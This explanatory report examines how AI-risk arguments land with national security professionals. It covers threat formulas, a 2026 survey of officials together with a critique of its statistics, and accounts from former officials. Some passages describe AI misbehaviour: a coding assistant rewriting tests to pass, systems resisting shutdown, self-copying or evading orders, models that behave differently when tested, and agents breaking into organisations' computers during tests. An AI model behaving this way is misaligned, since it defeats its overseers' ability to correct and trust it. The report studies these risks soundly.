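# AI risk arguments that persuade national security and foreign policy professionals

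## How national security professionals judge a threat

National security professionals are the officials, military officers, intelligence analysts and diplomats who work on defence, intelligence or foreign policy, and the experts who advise them. Since about 2018, researchers, think tanks, AI companies and campaigners have tried to convince this group that artificial intelligence could do harm on a national or global scale. Some of their arguments are about a rival state gaining a military lead, some about a terrorist getting help with a weapon, and some about AI systems that their own developers cannot control. Speakers also frame the same technology differently, by choosing which danger, actor and remedy to put first. Most of the evidence on how the audience responds is American and comes from surveys, exercises and first-hand accounts rather than controlled trials.

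The technology at issue is mainly "frontier" AI systems, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their day. They can write text and software, analyse scientific data and carry out a series of computer tasks with little supervision. Armies, companies and criminals can all use the same system, which is one reason why ways of thinking from the missile era do not suit it well.

### Planners, analysts and diplomats

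National security professionals hold a broad range of jobs, and the threats they worry about vary with the job. President George W. Bush's executive order on training them, in the Federal Register (2007), covers "professionals in national security positions" across the executive departments. It counts recovery from natural disasters as part of national security, alongside protection from terrorism.

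Defence planners prepare options for a president or commander to choose from, mostly for contingencies that never happen. Davidson, Brooking and Fernandes write in a discussion paper for the Council on Foreign Relations that each option is judged on whether the available forces can carry it out and whether it will achieve its objective. Diplomats maintain relationships that have no end date. In *State and Defense*, an article published by AFSA, the professional body of American diplomats, a diplomat puts diplomats' lack of force first among the differences between the two professions. In the Army War College podcast episode *DOS 101 Decoding the State Department Part 2*, the host recalls officers who talk about fixing a problem and getting out, and replies that for the State Department, leaving a country is the worst outcome.

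*Defense Is from Mars, State Is from Venus* (Rife and Hansen, 1998) describes military officers as working step by step towards one course of action and a definable end state, and as hating surprises. It describes diplomats as comfortable with compromise, and as seeing so many ways events could turn out that they distrust any single plan. Rife and Hansen were an Army officer and a diplomat who spent a year in neighbouring offices at Stanford. Their paper is partly a joke and rests on two people's impressions from the 1990s, so it is better evidence of how the professions see each other than of how they behave.

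Intelligence analysts estimate an adversary's capabilities and intentions. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Yarhi-Milo, examines how they judge intentions. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: how the Carter administration viewed the Soviet Union, how the Reagan administration viewed it in Reagan's second term, and how Britain viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War. Intelligence agencies tended to infer intentions from the adversary's military inventory, which they had spent years learning to count. Political leaders gave more weight to vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders in person. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which group was right.

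People in different roles will therefore probably ask different questions about the same AI briefing. A planner is likely to look for a scenario with an end state, and an analyst for something to count, such as chips or data centres. A diplomat will want to know which government to talk to.

### Capability times intent

The best-known rule for judging a threat is a multiplication. The political scientist J. David Singer published it in 1958, in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*:

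Threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

*The origin of threat assessment*, a blog post by Greenhough from Imperial College London, traces the rule to Singer's article. Greenhough had come across the rule as an analyst in the defence sector, where it was common wisdom. Defence people usually shorten it to "threat = capability × intent". This leaves out that Singer was describing how a threat looks to an observer, who has to estimate both factors and can be wrong about both.

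Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either is zero. British nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but American planners don't worry about them because Britain has no intent to attack. A small militant group may have strong intent but no means. Singer used the formula in an argument about disarmament, proposing that states reduce capability by handing their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough points out that the Cold War ended instead through a loss of intent, when the Soviet Union fell.

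If intelligence agencies infer a state's intentions from its military inventory, as Yarhi-Milo found, then they don't judge capability and intent separately in practice. When a state builds up its arms, analysts raise their estimate of its capability and, as a result, their estimate of its intent.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A second scheme takes in the defender's side. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which scientists from the Manhattan Project founded in 1945, applied it to AI in FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) and in a briefing booklet for policymakers, FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI, funded the work, and more than 300 people attended the workshops behind it. The scheme itself is older. American intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland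 Security commonly use it:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat means who acts and why. Vulnerability means where a system is open to failure, manipulation or misuse. Consequence means what happens when the failure comes, including how long the damage lasts and how far it spreads. Singer's formula fits inside the threat term, which FAS breaks down into intent and capability, so the full expression has four factors:

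Risk = (intent × capability) × vulnerability × consequence

The expression appeals to policymakers because lowering any one factor lowers the risk. FAS gives the example of polio, where vaccination cut vulnerability and transmission so far that the overall risk collapsed even though the virus survived. It also warns that the expression is a rule of thumb, because the factors affect one another. Attackers adapt to defences, and the damage from one event can change what everybody does next.

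### A missile programme in both models

Suppose a hostile neighbour is building ballistic missiles. Using Singer's formula, an analyst can estimate capability from test launches, range, accuracy and production rate, and intent from doctrine, public threats and where the launchers are. The evidence may be poor, but analysts know what kind of evidence would improve the estimates.

The wider scheme also considers the defender's vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack. The neighbour and its missiles are the threat. Gaps in radar coverage and aircraft parked in the open are vulnerabilities, and the consequences are deaths, lost airfields and perhaps a wider war. Some analysts multiply the three and read the product as an expected loss. In an invented example, an attack has a 2% chance of happening in a given year and a 50% chance of getting through, and would kill 10,000 people if it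 did. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year. New interceptors that halve the chance of getting through cut this to 50. If the neighbour responds by building more missiles, the figure rises again, which is the kind of interaction FAS has in mind.

People already work on reducing each part of a threat. Diplomacy and deterrence influence an adversary's intent, export controls limit its capability, air defence reduces vulnerability, and shelters and spare runways limit the consequences of an attack.

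### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Arguments about AI risk describe several kinds of danger, and only some of them resemble the missile programme.

Misuse is harm that people do using an AI system. A criminal gang might use one to find a flaw in a hospital's network, break in and demand a ransom. Uplift is what the system adds to the gang's ability beyond what other tools already provide. The term also applies to a state, or to a terrorist seeking a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), meaning a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon. In such cases, investigators try to establish who was responsible, which is called attribution.

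Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Developers train systems towards targets they can measure, and FAS notes that these are almost always stand-ins for what people want. For example, a coding assistant that is rewarded whenever a program passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program, even though nobody asked it to and no attack took place.

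Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, a system that manages a company's servers might continue a harmful operation after engineers order it to stop. If it had already copied itself to machines elsewhere, shutting down the company's servers would not stop it.

Misalignment, misuse and loss of control can occur separately or together. If a company catches its AI assistant rewriting tests and retrains it, the assistant was misaligned but the company never lost control. A criminal could cause loss of control through misuse by deliberately releasing a self-copying system. The word "safety" adds to the confusion. FAS observes that people use it for preventing accidents, defending against attackers and controlling misaligned systems, each of which has its own tools. An officer who hears "AI safety" may well think of a weapon that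 misfires.

### The empty cell

Misuse fits both models easily, with the gang as the actor and money as the motive. A misaligned system is harder to fit, as the table shows.

| Cell | Missile programme | Criminals using AI | Misaligned AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (Singer) | Range, accuracy, numbers | The gang's skill plus the uplift | Skills, tools and permissions of the system |
| Intent (Singer) | Doctrine, threats, deployments | Ransom | Empty: no person intends the harm |
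| Threat: who acts, and why | The neighbouring state | The gang | Empty, unless the system counts as an actor |
| Vulnerability | Radar gaps, exposed aircraft | Unpatched hospital computers | Poor training target, weak monitoring, wide access |
| Consequence | Deaths, lost bases, wider war | Cancelled operations, stolen records | Depends on what the system can reach |

With AI risk, the element that is hard to establish is intent in Singer's formula and threat in the wider scheme. The developers meant well, no foreign government gave an order, and listeners disagree about whether a program can intend anything. Analysts also can't judge intent in the usual ways, because a misaligned system has no ministers to meet and no troops to observe at a border.

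In a risk formula that multiplies factors such as intent and consequence, it is easy to treat an unknown value as zero. A listener who hears "nobody intends this" and enters zero for intent will conclude that the risk is zero, however large a catastrophe the speaker describes. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and nobody has measured how many professionals reason this way, but it would explain why an audience listens to a frightening scenario and then dismisses it as science fiction.

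A lack of intent does not always make a threat hard to assess. FAS readily applies the threat, vulnerability and consequence scheme to polio, and people who plan for hurricanes and epidemics are used to threats without intent. But they can estimate frequency from records of past storms and outbreaks, and hurricanes do not adapt to defenses. An advanced AI system could adapt to the measures against it, as a human adversary does, but analysts would have neither a motive to study nor a long record from which to estimate frequency.

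FAS deals with the gap by arguing that a vulnerability can produce the hostile actor, whereas in the missile case the actor was there from the start. A poor training target can give an AI system objectives that conflict with what people want, and testing may miss them if the system can tell it is being tested. Deployment then gives the system passwords, tools and permissions that make the hidden fault dangerous.

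Researchers who think such a system would do harm of its own accord appeal to convergent instrumental goals. Systems with very different objectives may take the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, because those steps help with nearly any objective. FAS reports controlled demonstrations in which models manipulated test conditions or resisted shutdown, but calls the evidence early and limited. Critics reply that many of the set-ups were artificial and that the prompts pushed the models towards the result. They want a clearer distinction between what a model can do under special conditions and what it is likely to do in ordinary use.

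How a listener fills the cell depends on what they already think of the technology, and FAS sorts these views into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks the field is overhyped and sees humans as the only actors. The "normal technology" camp expects AI to spread like electricity, with humans and institutions still in charge. The "autonomous power" camp thinks AI systems may become actors themselves. That camp talks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds them. The briefing booklet advises policymakers to ask anyone with a proposal who or what they treat as the relevant actor, and whether the evidence that would change their mind is likely to arrive in time. It seems wise for a speaker facing a sceptical audience to settle who or what the relevant actor is before discussing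 consequences.

### What "persuaded" can mean

Someone who reports that a briefing persuaded a group of officials may mean any of four things.

- They agreed that the risk is real. The evidence is a survey answer or a remark after the talk.
- They gave it time. They read the paper, asked their staff for a memo, or put the subject on the agenda of a crowded meeting.
- They supported a policy, such as a testing requirement, a budget line, an export control or a treaty.
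- They took a job in AI risk work, at a think tank, a company or a government institute.

The sacrifice a person makes tends to increase down the list, and so does the value of the evidence. Yarhi-Milo summarises similar reasoning about states by international relations theorists. An observer learns little from an action that requires no sacrifice, because both friendly and hostile governments could take it. Polite agreement after a briefing is weak evidence for the same reason. A colonel who gives up a career to work on AI risk provides stronger evidence, though only about that colonel's own views.

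People can skip steps on this list, however. FAS names several measures that members of opposed camps could support for different reasons, including better testing, more transparency about what AI models can do, and government staff who understand the technology. An official can support all of these while thinking that loss of control is a fantasy. Another may be convinced of the danger but do nothing because wars take up all their time. Two people who accept the same warning may also want opposite policies in response.

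### From competition with China to AI as an actor

The argument from competition, that the United States could fall behind China in AI, came first. Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and its final report in March 2021 presented AI as a strategic priority on which American leadership depended. The argument gave every profession in the audience something familiar to do, and the US government later restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

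OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months. Its release drew other people into the debate about AI risk. In May 2023, prominent AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, acknowledging that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm.

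Some security specialists disliked the mixing of catastrophic and existential risks. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, separated the two by the state's ability to respond. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and at first exceeds it. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in the irreversible collapse of civilisation or the death of all or nearly all people. CNAS urged practitioners to focus on catastrophic risks, which it considered less speculative and closer to existing priorities such as biological attack and nuclear escalation. Its framework listed alignment and loss of control among other technical problems, and it judged that current AI systems did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risk in any one domain.

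By May 2026, FAS had a separate heading for AI as a threat actor, though it was working with a funder that had long pushed this view. That summer, developers disclosed that AI agents had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests. Speakers who had relied on thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations could now cite these incidents.

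## What they already believe about AI risk

In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 people with experience in defence, intelligence, diplomacy and technology policy more than 70 questions about AI (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., *AI and the Future of National Security*, September 2026). The respondents most often named misuse by adversaries as a top threat. They also gave AI a substantial chance of escaping human control within ten years, but most thought it very unlikely that AI would wipe out humanity.

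### Who answered

IST sent 350 survey invitations, collected responses between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and offered a $150 honorarium to each person who completed the survey. Of the 111 who did, 87% serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years. Among those with government service, 47% had worked in the Department of Defense, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in the intelligence agencies. The group includes retired generals and former under secretaries. Researchers rarely get answers from such people. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that one of the survey's authors said at the launch event that her own organisation had found them very difficult to reach.

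The respondents are not a cross-section of the profession, though. IST recruited through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest other people. As a result, 93% of the sample had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% deal with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. More than two thirds of the people IST invited did not complete the survey, and those with little interest in AI were probably the most likely to ignore the invitation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may over-represent people who consider AI an important policy issue.

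The Future of Life Institute, which also paid for the FAS work on AI risk, funded the survey. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing suggests that the funder altered any answers. But IST was already working on the subject, and two of the survey's authors had helped write *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which covers warning signs and came out two months before the survey opened. Some of IST's contacts had probably come across the idea there or at IST's events.

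The survey also has smaller limits. Everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favored the options near the top. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have given the more respectable answer. All the respondents were based in the United States. The survey closed just before developers disclosed that summer's break-ins by AI agents, so respondents had not yet heard of them.

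### Misuse comes first

IST asked the respondents to rank their top three threats from AI to US national security. Adversarial misuse, such as biological and cyber weapons, made the top three for 72%, followed by automated disinformation with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and humans gradually ceding agency to AI each made the top three for 39%.

Misuse probably came first partly because it fits the threat formulas these professionals already use. Policymakers seem to have a similar preference. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* reports that risks tied to cybersecurity, misuse and national security often get their immediate attention, more than fairness or transparency do. The option's broad wording probably helped too, since someone worried about a Chinese cyber unit and someone worried about a lone bioterrorist could both choose it.

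Of the options named in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' written findings, the gradual ceding of agency is the closest to loss of control. Every option outside the leading four was a top-three choice for less than 39% of respondents, so if the list also included loss of control by name, most respondents left it out of their top three.

Almost two in five of these respondents put ceding agency among their top three threats, although it involves no enemy. It happens when people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take those decisions back. One respondent feared not knowing "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied". An official could have this worry without believing that a program will ever resist an order.

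Respondents put misuse first even though most expect AI to become highly capable. IST defined an AGI-like system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for when it would arrive was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. The median for superintelligence was 2038, although twenty people thought AGI would never progress to superintelligence.

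### A one-in-three chance of losing control

IST also asked how likely it is that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents said at least 10%. The middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) misreported this result in its own publicity. The median respondent put the chance of AI operating outside human control at 33%, but IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), said that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", as if 33% were the share of respondents who expected it. At the launch event, according to Mauro, the lead author described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control. About a quarter put the chance at 75% or more and could fairly be called confident, but the median respondent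 thought it twice as likely not to happen. The reporter DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*, accurately led with the share who gave at least 10%, but that is a low threshold when the median is 33%.

The respondents were less pessimistic about mass death. 26% put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% put it at 5% or more. Most respondents put the chance that AI drives humanity extinct within 50 years at less than 1%.

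### How one group can hold all these views

A person can, without contradiction, rank misuse first, see a one-in-three chance of losing control of AI, and doubt that AI will kill millions. A ranking only compares threats with one another, so someone who thinks AI may well escape human control can still rank misuse higher because it seems more certain, nearer, or more clearly part of their job.

The probabilities can be reconciled with some arithmetic. Suppose a respondent gives a 33% chance to AI operating outside human control and a 3% chance to the catastrophe. Even if every catastrophe this person has in mind begins with a loss of control, the share of such losses that end in 10 million deaths is at most

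0.03 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.09, or about one in eleven.

The real share is probably smaller, because misuse could also cause the catastrophe. So this respondent thinks society would usually survive losing control of AI.

It is hard to say what they imagine surviving, because "outside human control" can mean very different things. It might mean an AI agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company's servers until engineers shut it down, a government that depends so heavily on AI systems that it can no longer switch them off, or a superintelligence that nobody can stop. Someone could reasonably answer 90% with the escaped agent in mind, or 5% with the superintelligence in mind.

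IST did not settle what "loss of control" means. Its survey report describes the event simply as AI operating outside human control, while its press release adds "with no way to regain it", which would rule out the agent that engineers shut down. Researchers at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, have tried to clarify the term. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides loss of control into degrees. According to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, policymakers working on the subject currently lack "an actionable, shared understanding" of the term.

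The answers may have clustered at both ends because respondents read the question in different ways, or because they read it the same way and disagreed about AI. The published figures don't show which. Respondents gave more conditional answers to a more concrete question. Among the 42 people who took an optional section on cybersecurity, 48% said that regaining control of a system that had exceeded its scope "depends entirely on implementation".

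The format may also explain some of the gap. Respondents supplied their own number for loss of control, but for catastrophe and extinction they chose from a list of ranges that included very low ones. Listing small ranges can make a small answer seem more normal. Some respondents also found forecasting awkward. When the timeline questions from IST asked for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the event, 17 people gave years in an illogical order. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues kept those respondents' best guesses and discarded the other two dates. Some figures in the survey are therefore probably not worked-out positions.

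### The 61% figure

Most of the experts in the *AI Risk Barometer*, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), think the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is at or above the level they would accept, according to IST's press release. The project page traces the question to Arthur Compton, a Manhattan Project physicist who worked on the odds that a nuclear test would end in catastrophe. IST wanted to know how officials weigh comparable odds for AI.

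Respondents were asked the maximum risk of catastrophe society should accept for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, put the limit below 1%. Another 26% would accept a risk of 5% or more, including the 12% of all respondents who would accept 20% or more. A further 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared each person's limit with that person's risk estimate. Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. The headcounts below are calculated from the published percentages.

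| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% figure combines the top two rows, which total 34 people. They make up about 31% of the 111 people who took the survey.

The nine people in the middle row chose the same range for both answers, so they might think the risk is slightly above their limit or slightly below it. Without them the figure is 45%, which is not a majority, but IST titled one chart "Most experts place the AI-catastrophe risk above their own acceptable threshold".

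The other 55 people's views are unknown, so the share of the whole sample who put the risk at or above their own limit could be anywhere from 31% (if none of the 55 did) to 80% (if all of them did). A random sample of 56 people would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. A speaker citing the result could say that about a third of the respondents put the risk at or above their own limit, and that half gave no pair of answers to compare. This is less striking than 61%, but the speaker could defend it to someone who has read the report.

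### How other groups answer

The nearest comparison is a Forecasting Research Institute panel that collects predictions from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. Two of the IST survey's four authors work at the institute, so the panel is not a fully independent check. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round of questions from May and June 2026, when the IST survey was also open. The table shows both sets of results, and its last two columns show why their percentages are not directly comparable.

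| Asked by | Median or share | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Median expert: 62% | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Median: 33% | AI operates outside human control | Ten years |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 40% of respondents gave 5% or more | AI-caused catastrophe kills over 10 million | Before 2050 |
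| Forecasting Research Institute | Median expert: 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2050 |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Most respondents gave under 1% | AI-driven extinction | Within 50 years |

Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, some 80 times the threshold in the IST question. Any catastrophe that large would also meet IST's threshold, so an expert who gives it a 5% chance, as the median expert did for a world of rapid AI progress, should give at least 5% to the event IST asked about. Most of IST's respondents gave less than 5%. The experts' estimate for slow progress, 1%, is compatible with the security professionals' answers. IST's recruitment method does not seem to have produced a group unusually alarmed about mass death, though it may have affected the other answers.

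The groups may differ more over where harm will come from. The forecasters most often expected a major harm event to arise from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and the deliberate weaponisation of AI ranked lower, in the same tier as transport accidents. Security professionals ranked harm from an adversary first. Labels explain part of the difference, since IST counted cyber weapons as misuse, while the forecasters had cyberattacks as a separate category. IST also asked about threats to the United States, whereas the forecasters were considering harm in general. But the forecasters put infrastructure failure through error, which involves no adversary, near the top of their list.

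AI specialists share some of security professionals' concerns. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an MIT survey of 272 international AI experts, who placed information and national security among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risk over the next five years.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor that sells AI and cybersecurity services to the US government, commissioned a survey of 105 federal IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in April 2026. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap*, 79% were very or extremely worried that adversaries would use AI to speed up cyberattacks in the next 12 to 18 months. When asked about deploying AI agents in their own agencies, they most often mentioned protecting sensitive or classified data, followed by preventing unauthorised actions. An agent taking unauthorised actions is close to what AI researchers mean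 by a small loss of control, but these managers saw it as an ordinary problem of running a network. Booz Allen has a commercial interest in such worries, but the concern about adversaries matches IST's ranking and comes from people who run computer systems rather than study AI risk.

Both samples are American, and a British or Chinese official might rank the threats differently.

### Why the ranking is not a guide to persuasion

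IST's survey recorded what people believed at one moment and did not show them any arguments, so the 72% does not prove that misuse is the most persuasive argument. Respondents could have formed their beliefs through a briefing, a classified report, twenty years of counter-terrorism work or the news. Without an earlier measurement of the same people or a comparison group, the survey cannot show that any argument changed anyone's mind.

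The most popular belief may be a poor target for persuasion. If nearly three quarters of an audience already rank misuse among their top threats, most listeners will agree with a talk about misuse, but it may change very little. Opinions on loss of control vary widely, so an argument about it, whether good or bad, has more room to change minds. This is an inference from how the answers are distributed, and testing it would require giving different arguments to comparable groups of officials.

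We also can't tell from the answers what people would do, since a confidential survey response doesn't commit them to anything. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about trading off the speed of AI development against safety, 38% of respondents wanted a balance, 29% leaned towards speed and 32% towards safety. Only 12% strongly prioritised safety. Some people who think the risk already exceeds their own limit may still choose to continue at the present pace, perhaps because they think a rival would not slow down.

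The lead author told the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) that the findings can serve as a baseline, and that she was sure the incidents disclosed after the survey closed would have influenced the answers. IST could test this by surveying the same people again. If their median for loss of control had risen well above 33%, the incidents would be a more likely cause than any briefing, though much else happened that summer.

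## What veterans who took up AI risk say persuaded them

The closest evidence of how security professionals formed their views on AI comes from former officials' talks, testimony and interviews. Most explain why they think the danger is serious but don't describe being persuaded, so listeners have to infer which argument persuaded them, if any did. The people discussed here are all American, and most worked at the Pentagon or the White House.

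Misuse, the threat that IST's respondents ranked first, comes up in several of these accounts but is rarely the main argument. Two of the veterans rely heavily on the warnings of AI scientists, and two others on the armed forces' own trouble with complex technology. Those who went to work for AI companies talk mainly about China.

### The scientists' warning

Mark Beall comes closest to describing how he was persuaded. He was the first AI policy director at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and according to his profile at the Federation of American Scientists, he now handles relations with Congress and the executive branch for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a May 2025 talk to AI engineers and researchers, Beall (2025) recalled being in his Pentagon office in 2018, watching Xi Jinping's New Year speech. *The Master Algorithm*, a book about machine learning,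 was on the shelf behind Xi. Beall said the Defense Department's leaders took the book's presence as a very clear sign of the stakes.

His other memory is of 11 September 2001, when he was in his last year at a military high school. He later spent a lot of time in Afghanistan and studied how the government had failed to prevent the attacks. He concluded that it had enough data and expertise but too little imagination, and he fears the same failure with AGI.

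Beall's memory of the bookshelf is about competition with China, and his memory of September 11 explains why he doesn't want to wait for proof. Neither is a reason to think that an AI system would escape control. For that danger, he relies on the people building the technology. He told the audience that leading scientists and the heads of the top American AI companies had publicly given the same assessment, and that only a fool would dismiss a warning from people who were buying remote bunkers.

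Beall now ranks AGI above both nuclear weapons and competition with China. He may have come to AI through competition with China and started worrying about loss of control later, though he doesn't say so. His proposals cover both concerns. He wants tighter export controls and faster military adoption of AI, but also alignment research funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project, a treaty with China and, if necessary, nationalisation.

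Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, also cites the scientists. In a June 2023 interview, *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), he called it "pretty stunning" that most of the leading AI researchers had backed the previous month's statement on extinction risk. He said they would agree much less about when extinction might happen, or whether cyberweapons, bioweapons, disinformation or misalignment would cause it. He therefore favoured measures that would help in many scenarios, such as safety testing, better laboratory security and care over publishing models, since a model can't be withdrawn once it is published.

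Schneider objected that Matheny, who had run forecasting tournaments for the intelligence agencies, should know better than to defer to experts. Matheny replied that the tournaments had shown that the average of many people's judgments is usually better than the view of a few recognised experts, not that expertise is worthless. In Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, he explains that averaging tends to cancel out bias when people draw on different information and different mental models. AI researchers, however, read much of the same work and train in the same places, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests.

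Matheny was worried about human extinction before he entered government, so he, too, is not a security official won over by an argument about AI. The Cipher Brief's *Meet The 'Apocaloptimist' of National Security Dr. Jason Matheny* mentions a paper he wrote in 2007 on reducing that risk, and the introduction to his 2016 talk, *Government driven science and technology*, says he had worked on existential risk at Oxford. His host on the Business for Good Podcast (2023) says Matheny left a campaign for lab-grown meat because he had come to believe that the only real threat to technological progress was an apocalyptic catastrophe, and gives a synthetic virus and an asteroid as examples.

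Matheny then put this concern in terms his colleagues could use. He directed IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, from 2015 to 2018. While he was there, the agency began asking whether it would regret developing a technology if someone stole it, how long a terrorist group would need to turn it into a weapon, and whether defences could come first. His career shows that someone with these worries can reach the top of the profession, but it is weak evidence about whether the same worries would persuade an official who didn't already have them.

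### Accidents in the armed forces' own systems

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote about loss of control more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. His 2018 paper for CNAS, *Technology Roulette*, has a subtitle that begins "Managing Loss of Control". He wrote it while advising the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. He is an exception to the pattern in which competition with China comes first and loss of control comes later, if at all.

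Danzig accepts that the American military has pressing reasons to seek better technology than any adversary, but argues that superiority is not the same as security. From experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems, he concludes that complex, opaque new technologies that interact with one another will most likely produce accidents, sabotage and emergent effects. Emergent effects are behaviour that nobody designed, arising when parts of a system, or several systems, interact. The abstract of his talk on the report, University of Oxford's *Technology Roulette*, presents some loss of control by the American security establishment as inevitable.

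This argument doesn't depend on an AI system having its own aims, or on a hostile state. If an American weapon fails because of its own software, the damage is the same whether China is one year behind or ten. The argument also gives listeners a substitute for intent in a threat formula, because officers already investigate crashes that nobody intended. But they may picture only accidents that engineers can trace and fix, and never consider a system that resists being fixed.

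A retired vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from two government research agencies spoke at the report's launch. This shows that the subject got a serious hearing, but not that the speakers agreed with Danzig. In the report, he makes an argument but doesn't describe how he changed his mind. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he discusses how AI will affect cybersecurity and criticises the Pentagon's rigid structure for giving too little weight to AI and cybersecurity.

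Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Joint AI Center, has similar reasons. He and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, wrote the foreword to the survey report by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues in September 2026. They write that the Pentagon's hardest-won lesson from its early use of military AI is that the algorithms fail where the data are worst, the testing falls short and the stakes are highest. The lesson probably comes from Shanahan's own experience, though the foreword doesn't separate the two men's views.

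Shanahan and Reiner then use the foreword to discuss loss of control, pointing out that specialists still disagree about whether people would notice it before it mattered. They want government and companies to build the testing capacity that could settle the question. People who have bought aircraft or software for the armed forces will recognize this as a complaint about a product that nobody has tested properly.

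### Guardrails without the extinction argument

In 2025 Shanahan also endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The book makes the most extreme version of the loss-of-control argument, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In his comment, published in MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, Shanahan says he is sceptical that AI development is heading towards human extinction, but that this "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". He still thinks the book's proposals for global guardrails deserve serious consideration.

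The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a different version of the comment, in which Shanahan calls the book valuable whatever readers think of its central argument. Both versions include his scepticism. Promoters choose comments that help sell a book, so a doubt left in the final text is probably sincere.

Jon Wolfsthal, who was responsible for arms control at the National Security Council, endorsed the book for another reason. He expects companies to keep building towards superintelligence, because of their incentives, unless governments act together. Arms-control specialists have long worked on problems like this, where no party wants to stop alone. An official can find this argument persuasive without deciding how likely extinction is.

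Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, takes existential risk seriously enough to include it in his framework for AI, but it doesn't dominate his policy. In an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, which 80,000 Hours' *Inside the Biden admin's AI Policy approach* summarises, he sorts the risks and opportunities of AI into security, economics, society and existential questions. He calls competition with China a "chronic condition" that no grand bargain can cure, but says intensive diplomacy could keep it from turning into conflict even if AI becomes very powerful. Beall, who also fears both China and superintelligence, thinks the United States probably needs a grand bargain with China.

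None of these people rejects the case for AI risk outright, but this doesn't show that few veterans do, because an officer who finds a briefing on superintelligence silly has little reason to write about it.

### Veterans who work for AI companies

Tarun Chhabra coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council and now leads national security work at Anthropic. In *Cracking the Code*, a July 2025 panel discussion at the Aspen Security Forum, he said the United States was competing with China to have the most advanced models, to spread them around the world and to adopt them. He warned that the United States would face a "strategic surprise" if it adopted them too slowly, even if it won the other two contests.

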